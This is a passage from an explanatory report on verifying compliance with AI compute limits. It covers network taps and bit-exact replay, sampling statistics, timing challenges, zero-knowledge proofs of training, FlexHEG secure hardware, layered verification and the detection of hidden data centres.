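5. The developer takes the matching traffic to a separate set of computers inside its own facility. They have no outside connection, and they first confirm that the traffic matches the hashes.
6. These computers replay the job from its declared input. The machine that does the calculation never receives the declared output, so it has nothing to copy.
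7. Each side compares the result with the declaration on its own equipment. Only a short answer in an agreed format leaves the facility, such as "pass" or "fail".

The developer cannot choose which traffic to commit to, because the taps hash everything that passes through them. This is an advantage over a log that the developer writes itself. As in Simmons's scheme for seismic data, each side needs to trust only its own equipment and a few simple optical parts that both can inspect. The taps still need physical protection because they are in the developer's building.

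The design suits inference better than training because an inference server exchanges fairly small amounts of text with the outside world, while servers training a model together exchange enormous quantities of numbers, which are much harder to record.

### Why the replay has to match exactly

A replay is most useful if an honest one always gives exactly the declared output. Computers make this difficult because they round numbers, and the result of rounding can depend on the order of the calculation. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit number format:

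(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

The second answer is wrong because the format cannot represent −65,503, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip and the software. In another example, the same short multiplication gives 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that accepting small differences between an original run and its replay gives a dishonest developer plausible deniability. The developer could alter its software or hide information in a model's outputs, then blame the differences on rounding. Statistical tests can limit how much it could hide this way but can't rule it out. If honest replays match to the last bit, the developer can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

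Recomputation and timed challenges can often test a declaration about inference. Cankaya ran several language models repeatedly on rented GPUs and got identical results as long as the GPU model, the software, the number format, the way the GPUs shared the work, and the batch size (the number of requests a GPU processes together) stayed the same. Results also matched across different cards of the same GPU model from two providers. They varied only with some software for compressed models, which adds parts of a sum in whatever order they finish.

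Most of these conditions rarely change. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it adds only one whole number per pass through the model.

The verifier does not need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted every bit of the results from four types of Nvidia GPU. Most of his tests covered single blocks of a model with 4 billion parameters, but he also checked one complete pass through the model. Badash and colleagues' program exactly reproduced GPU multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in every test, across three chip designs and three number formats.

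Rounding errors can also work as evidence. If a developer declares an A100 but the errors match an H100, the declaration is false. But the errors can't identify an individual chip, because all chips of one model make the same errors.

Not every inference system is this consistent. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that only 16 of 20 repeated inferences with the same model and input gave the same text. A verifier would have to test each system's consistency before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

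Training is harder to repeat. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that ordinary GPU training does not give identical results each time. Forcing it to do so added 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Larger models often need several GPUs to share the calculation of each layer, and the settings that make results repeatable then cut the speed of communication between GPUs by 64% to 89%. The researchers propose special software to avoid this loss, but it does not exist yet.

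Each training step also starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so a verifier can't replay a step without a copy of those weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one copy takes up about 810 gigabytes, and 100 copies take up about 81 terabytes. A company with a large cluster can afford that much storage, but a full run has far more than 100 steps. For a verifier to check older steps, the developer would have to keep many more copies or recreate them from occasional checkpoints.

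### How many records to check

If a share *p* of the records is false, *n* random checks find at least one false record with probability

P(find) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When 1% are false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

| Share of records that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

Because the formula does not include the total number of records, 300 checks are about as informative for a billion records as for a hundred thousand, so sampling takes very little work for a large data centre. Sampling is much less useful for catching rare events. If a single false record among a billion could conceal something serious, 300 checks would almost certainly miss it.

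The formula assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If it does so only half the time, the chance that 300 checks find a problem falls from 95% to 78%. Honest records can also fail because of a fault in a chip or an error in the replay software. If that happens to one honest record in a thousand, 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. The two sides would need to measure the false alarm rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate a failure. Otherwise, a verifier used to false alarms might ignore a check that had exposed a false record.

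Sampling gives no information at all about work that nobody recorded. Suppose a developer runs a million jobs, records 990,000 of them accurately and leaves out the other 10,000. Every check will pass, even if the verifier replays all 990,000 records. One per cent of the jobs are missing, but none of the records are false, so *p* is zero and

P(find) = 1 − (1 − 0)^n = 0

In Gloria Z's terms, replay tests whether a declaration is accurate, not whether it is complete. It can still help check completeness indirectly, because the limits that power readings place on undeclared work assume that the declared work ran. Network taps also help, because the developer must explain any traffic that an undeclared job sends out of the enclosure, but they help less when the job sends out very little.

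### Questions with a time limit

Undeclared work has to use some of a chip's memory and processing time. A verifier can look for it by giving the chip a task that needs a known amount of either and timing the answer.

To test whether data are in a chip's memory, the verifier first fills part of the memory with random numbers, which nobody can compress. At an unpredictable time, it sends a nonce and asks for a hash that depends on both the nonce and the stored numbers. A correct answer shows that someone still has the numbers. A fast answer suggests that they are still in the chip's own memory, because fetching them from elsewhere causes a delay of roughly

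delay ≈ amount of data moved / speed of the connection

Moving 20 gigabytes over a connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second, for example, takes 0.4 seconds.

If the random numbers fill the whole memory, there is no room for a hidden model. On a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, 60 gigabytes of random numbers leave 20 for everything else, which is just enough for the weights of a 10-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each. But permitted work also needs memory, so a verifier can fill all of it only when the chip is idle or between jobs. The answer also applies only to the moment of the test, so the verifier has to repeat the test at random times.

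In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested whether a memory challenge of this kind and three computing puzzles could reveal a GPU's activity to a verifier that trusted neither the GPU nor the server around it.

| Challenge | What the GPU has to do | What delays the answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search puzzle | Try many inputs until a hash falls below a target | Other work that uses the processor and memory | Constant power use |
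| Sequential puzzle | Square large numbers again and again, in order | Work on the GPU's general-purpose circuits | Constant computation |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | AI models that use the same specialised circuits | High power use |
| Memory test | Hash random numbers stored in its memory | Having to fetch the numbers from outside the GPU | Memory that other work cannot use |

Running a language model at the same time delayed the answers to all three puzzles, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The times for the search puzzle vary a lot even on a GPU with nothing else to do, because finding a solution is partly luck. They follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of an answer taking more than twice the average time is

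e^(−2) ≈ 13.5%

One slow answer therefore means little, and the verifier has to average many. The sequential puzzle takes a more predictable time.

The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues used a 60-gigabyte block of random numbers on an H100. When they moved the block to the server's main memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, which was easy to see. They also ran a 72-billion-parameter model, which did not fit in the GPU's memory beside the block. Part of the block moved out, causing a noticeable delay. The test had almost no effect on power use or on the speed of permitted work.

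These results show that the signals exist, but not how reliable they would be in an inspection. Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and did not measure how often the tests raise false alarms or miss detections. They describe the tests as indicators, not as cryptographic proof. They also accept that another GPU of the same model could answer in place of the one under test, which would be a serious weakness for a verifier interested in one particular chip. A slow answer may be good evidence that something else was using the GPU, but it doesn't show what that was.

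### How far away is the chip?

Timing can also test where a chip is. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would attest to their location by answering servers in different parts of the world. If a server sends a nonce and receives the signed answer after a time *t*, the chip can be no further away than

distance ≤ c × t / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. An answer after 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 450 kilometres. The true distance is probably shorter, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed and cables rarely run in a straight line.

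The prover can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow answer is consistent with any location, including one close to the server. Timing works well for a rule that chips must stay in a certain region, because an honest owner has every reason to let them answer quickly. Each response time puts the chip within a circle around the server that measured it, so a verifier with several servers can narrow the location to the area where all the circles overlap.

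The time the chip spends signing also counts towards *t*. Each millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the bound, so Parno could not use timing with the slow TPMs of 2008.

The test locates whatever device holds the chip's private key, which may not be the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, because someone who extracted the key could answer the challenge from somewhere else.

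### Proofs that need no replay

A zero-knowledge proof could let a verifier check a computation without repeating it or seeing the data, so neither side would need a trusted cluster. For inference, a developer publishes a hash of its model's weights, then proves that it knows weights that match the hash and turn input *x* into output *y*. The verifier can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

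Producing the proof is slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that needs just under 15 minutes for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* reports a test in which one inference on a 70-billion-parameter model took about 13.9 hours to calculate and prove. Nearly all of that time went into running the model in a form that suits the proof. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

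To save time, that system divided the calculation into 163 chunks and proved only five. If one chunk were false and the choice were random, the proof would catch it with a probability of 5/163, or about 3%. If 100 inferences each contained one false chunk, the chance of catching at least one would rise to

1 − (158/163)^100 ≈ 96%

but at 13.9 hours each, those inferences would take 58 days.

Existing systems also convert the model's numbers to a format with exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU normally performs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the purpose is to show which operations the GPUs actually carried out.

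Their own proposal for training combines a proof with commitments, network taps and a partial replay:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the model's design, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. The verifier picks a step and a random selection of numbers from it.
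4. The developer reloads the weights for that step, repeats the calculation on its own GPUs and gives the numbers to a proof program.
5. The program proves that the numbers match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic connecting them is correct, including the GPU's rounding.

If 1% of the numbers were wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks would all miss them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. The verifier never sees the numbers or the model's design. Without the taps, every hash would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place.

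The proofs can also carry a running total of the operations:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step *t*

The developer commits to a maximum before the run, and each proof shows that the total is still below that maximum. A regulator would then have a count of the run's operations without guessing at utilisation.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the calculations repeatable. That is far below the factor of about 500,000 that Baker and colleagues reported for earlier methods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months (mid-2029), compared with six to ten years for specially designed verification chips.

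That timetable looks optimistic. Nobody has measured the total overhead on a real run, and the proposal lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights. According to the proposal, nobody has demonstrated one for a model with at least a million parameters. This presumably means in the GPU's own arithmetic, because the proposal also cites proofs of training steps for larger models in the exact format. The researchers say they would have to redesign the protocol if such a proof turns out to be impractical.

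The scheme also covers only the first and largest stage of training, and only for dense models. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each piece of text. Several of the largest models with published designs are mixture-of-experts models.

A valid proof shows that someone followed a procedure, but it may reveal little about the resulting model, including whether it is capable, safe or in use anywhere. The running total is also limited, because it counts only the operations in the run that the developer declared. If other chips trained a second model at the same time, every proof about the first would still be valid.

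## Should verification rest on trusted chips or on checks outside them?

Logs, taps and replays all need equipment in the developer's data centre. Some researchers want every AI chip to sit beside a secure device that both sides trust. Others think rival states will never trust the same complex device, so each side should build its own and use it to check the other side's.

### A secure processor beside every chip

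*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that states may be willing to limit AI development, but only if they know that their rivals are doing the same. Letting a rival's inspectors check could expose military or commercial secrets. A neutral body could inspect everything and report only whether each state had complied, but the researchers doubt that the major powers would agree on one. They propose giving that role to a device built into the hardware, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG.

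A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor". This processor examines the data and instructions that enter and leave the chip, then signs a short claim, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the signing key and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it. The design would be open source, so any government could study it and check finished samples against the published plans.

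The device can enforce rules as well as verify claims. It could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and stop the AI chip if the owner didn't install it. An update might need signatures from several governments, so that none of them could change the rules alone.

Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, compare verification hardware to a car's odometer, which let honest used-car sellers prove how far a car had travelled. They think the technology would help AI developers in the same way, but that the market won't produce it in time. They propose a three-year public research programme costing about $30 million, after which industry would take over. The comparison also suggests a limit, since an odometer only counts wheel turns and a buyer still has to judge the engine.

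### What the data path adds

A chip that works on a large model does much the same matrix multiplications as a chip that works on a small one, so a meter inside a single chip reveals little about the whole job. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would therefore place part of the device directly on the chip's data path. They call this part the interlock. Everything that enters or leaves the chip has to pass through it, so it can record which chips exchanged data. It can then count the operations behind a particular model:

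1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory, and its interlock sets a counter to zero.
2. When a chip sends data, the interlock attaches a log of the operations performed by every chip whose work could have influenced those data.
3. The receiving interlock merges this log with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips kept a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. A log with a separate entry for each chip would list 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly add up to 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

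This count is closer to the legal definition of training compute than a chip's total would be, because the final model's log excludes failed experiments on other chips. The count still differs from the legal definition. Petrie and Aarne note that the log may omit work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate training data, and the European Commission counts some of that work.

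Data from outside the cluster are also a problem because they could contain the results of earlier training. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor check where such data came from, or having the interlock accept them only after a delay. If the device stopped every run at 10^26 FLOP and outside data were delayed by three months, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 by joining ten runs.

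The interlock does not itself count the operations inside a chip. Petrie and Aarne assume it can get this figure from the chip's performance counters, the programs it runs or its power use, all of which have the weaknesses described in earlier sections. The guarantee processor could also repeat a random part of the chip's calculations to check them. The interlock would thus give strong evidence of which chips contributed to a model, but somewhat weaker evidence of how many operations they performed.

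The amount of data an outside device must handle also depends on where it sits. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with nearby GPUs and 128 with the rest of the server. By Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate, encrypting these streams would take computing power equal to 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own, respectively. The quickest option is to replace the server's network card, but a device in that position could monitor only the traffic that passes through the card.

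The enclosure may be harder to build than the processor. A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to get through the enclosure without leaving an opening for tools. Repairing a chip also requires breaking the seal, and AI chips fail often. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems.

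Petrie and Aarne also expect that a state could probably break into the best enclosures available today, although they can't estimate the cost per chip. If the aim is only to verify past work, inspectors just need to be able to find traces of a break-in. A device that has to enforce a rule in future must disable the chip before an intruder disables the device.

### Can two rivals trust the same chip?

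No accepted method can prove that a complex chip contains no hidden weakness. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This doesn't add or move any circuits, so even an electron microscope may not reveal the change. Arms-control researchers worked for decades on electronics that two nuclear powers could both trust, and succeeded only with very simple circuits. Petrie and Aarne accept that a state helping to design a FlexHEG could plant a flaw that would be very hard to find.

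The alternative is the system of network taps and replays from the previous section, in which the developer gets a copy of every hash that the verifier's tap sends. The copy comes from a splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre without any electronics. The developer's converter then turns the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in its wavelength. The converter can also change the timing, in case a message is hidden there. A second splitter returns a copy of the converted light to the verifier's equipment, which checks that the developer has not changed the hash.

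The splitters contain no software or memory, and either side can take one to a laboratory and cut it open. The system's supporters hope to install it within months, for less than a tenth of the cost of the chips it monitors.

In return, the verifier needs much better access to the building. An undeclared job might send its results past the taps by radio or through the power cables, so the two sides need filters, cameras and perhaps guards. A FlexHEG, by contrast, would have built-in protection and might need only occasional inspections.

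The two approaches overlap more than the debate between their supporters suggests. A FlexHEG with an interlock does not require anyone to trust the AI chip, and Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting guarantee processors from several manufacturers and comparing their outputs. Baker and colleagues classify FlexHEGs as a kind of network tap. The two sides still disagree about whether a state would trust a small sealed device that spends years in a rival's hands. FlexHEG's own designers expect states to be able to open the enclosure, so the sceptics have the better argument about treaties. Their argument is weaker for domestic regulation, where the prover is a company and the regulator can choose the supplier.

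### Faults, errors and cheating

Exact replay may restrict what developers can do, especially in training. An update to a compiler or math library can change the last few bits of a result, so a developer might have to freeze its software or retest it after each update. Because this burden falls on honest work as well as dishonest work, every developer has a reason to move its most demanding work to unmonitored chips.

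Some rules would also produce many false alarms. A replay can show whether a company used an approved model, but not whether it used the model for an approved purpose. AI programs might have to judge the purpose from the records, and they would sometimes be wrong.

A failed check doesn't reveal whether the developer cheated or something malfunctioned, and that doubt weakens deterrence. Let *d* be the chance that a check flags cheating, *a* the chance that the verifier then correctly attributes the flag to cheating, L the prover's loss if that happens, and G its gain from cheating. A prover that weighs only these has a reason to comply if

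d × a × L > G

If checks catch 90% of cheating but the verifier dismisses nine out of ten flags as faults, *d* × *a* is 0.09, and the loss has to be more than 11 times the gain.

A careful cheat might therefore try to stay within the normal rate of faults. Suppose that one honest record in 1,000 fails and the verifier checks 1,000 records a day, so it expects one failure a day. If the developer falsifies another record in every 1,000, there will be about two failures a day, and the excess will reach three standard deviations after nine days. If it falsifies only one in 10,000, the excess after *t* days is 0.1*t*, while the standard deviation is √*t*. The excess then reaches three standard deviations when

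0.1 × t = 3 × √t

which takes 900 days. With 10,000 checks a day, it would take 90. So more sampling can expose even a patient cheat, as long as the verifier knows the honest fault rate. A prover that planned to cheat would therefore want that rate to look high when the two sides measured it.

A verifier could investigate a failure in increasingly detailed stages until it determines whether the cause was error or cheating. But each stage reveals more about the developer's work, so the developer would want a limit on how often the verifier could start an investigation.

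False alarms are also a problem for FlexHEGs, and a worse one if the device can destroy the chip. If the device wrongly flags a secret program, the developer may not want to reveal the program to show that it is harmless. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead write a small, harmless program that sets off the same alarm. This would show that the rule can produce false alarms, but not that the original alarm was false.

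### Six layers, and whether they fail together

Baker and colleagues would not rely on either approach alone. They describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that depend on people.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips did | The verifier may not trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
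| Network taps | Data that pass between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Signs that the declared work explains all the computation | The analysis probably needs a cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | They depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
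| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, agents and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

They call the layers "largely independent" and think each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. They also expect the three technical layers to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress.

Independence matters a great deal. If two layers each miss 20% of violations and their failures are unrelated, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Now suppose that a shared weakness defeats both layers with probability *c*, and that they otherwise miss violations with probabilities m_A and m_B. Then

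P(both miss) = c + (1 − c) × m_A × m_B

If *c* is 10% and each layer still misses 20% overall, m_A and m_B are each about 11%. The chance that both layers miss a violation is also about 11%, nearly three times as high as before. Adding a third layer with the same weakness could not bring that chance below 10%.

Network taps record data and power meters record energy, so someone who forged a tap's data would not change a meter's reading. But Baker and colleagues' plans for both taps and meters include trusted clusters, which would rerun or analyse the declared work. If a prover could make such a cluster confirm a false declaration, the declaration would seem to match the tap's data and explain the energy used.

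The taps and meters are therefore largely independent as instruments, but the analysis of their data may not be. Using two clusters with different chips, built by different teams, would help. Even then, both layers would depend on the security of the same building, and neither would give evidence about a building without them.

The layers that depend on people can also fail together. If only a few loyal employees know about a violation, neither interviews nor a whistleblower programme is likely to expose it. A technical layer and a human layer should still be more independent of each other than two technical layers, because hacking a cluster does not stop an engineer from reporting a violation.

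### What is ready

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. He rates physical inspections, cloud companies' records and coarse power monitoring as deployable now. Software that estimates a chip's location from response times is one category lower, and he cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years. On-chip meters, FlexHEGs and proofs of training all still need research. At the time of his review in April, Ansari knew of no study that had measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Kimpson has since measured this, but on only one GPU.

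Building FlexHEGs into new AI chips would take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add them to all the leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too slow to train leading models. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, both steps would be finished between 2030 and 2034. Devices added to existing chips could be ready sooner but might be easier for an owner to disconnect.

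A ranking by readiness does not show which part of an agreement would fail first. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to the first task. They consider that task solvable even without better technology, because inspectors who can't verify what a data centre is doing can have its power cut off. On this view, verification technology mainly allows permitted work to continue. But they did not examine how the United States and China would check each other, which is where the argument over trusted chips matters most.

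Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 H100s.

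The table compares a site's visibility with how quickly it could complete a training run, assuming each H100 performs 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation.

| H100s at the site | What outsiders could see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 29 days | 8 years |
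| 10,000 | Large cooling plant on a small building | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | A very large site that would be difficult to hide | 7 hours | 29 days |

These descriptions assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is trying to, outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They admit that they studied concealment only briefly and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

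### What the choice depends on

A company that wants to break domestic rules has to keep its employees quiet, so it can probably tamper with only a few chips. Ansari suggests that the counters already in AI chips could be enough for cooperative companies in the near term, and that an enclosed guarantee processor would suit international agreements better. A state could secretly put hundreds of specialists to work on defeating the device. If it broke the agreement openly, taps and meters would reveal the violation but could not stop it. Only a device that can disable the chip might stop it, and a state could assign thousands of people to defeating that device.

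The sooner an agreement is needed, the stronger the case for outside checks. If governments wanted one within a year or two, they would have to use inspections, power meters and perhaps taps, because few chips would have anything better built in. If they expected to need one in the 2030s, it would make sense to start work on secure hardware now, while a handful of companies still make nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last.

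A sealed device may be preferable to outside checks where access is limited. Taps and meters need guards or frequent inspections, which a government may refuse to allow in a military data centre. A sealed device that reports one agreed fact might then provide the only available evidence, even if the verifier trusts it less.

Perhaps the hardest question is how much undeclared compute matters, because the answer depends on how dangerous a model of a given size would be. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set limits on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. To exceed the highest limit, a violator would need to run a very large site for months, and other countries would have a fair chance of finding it. But 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed the lowest limit in a month, however well the verifier monitored the chips it knew about. A limit that is easy to police today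 may have to fall as training methods improve.
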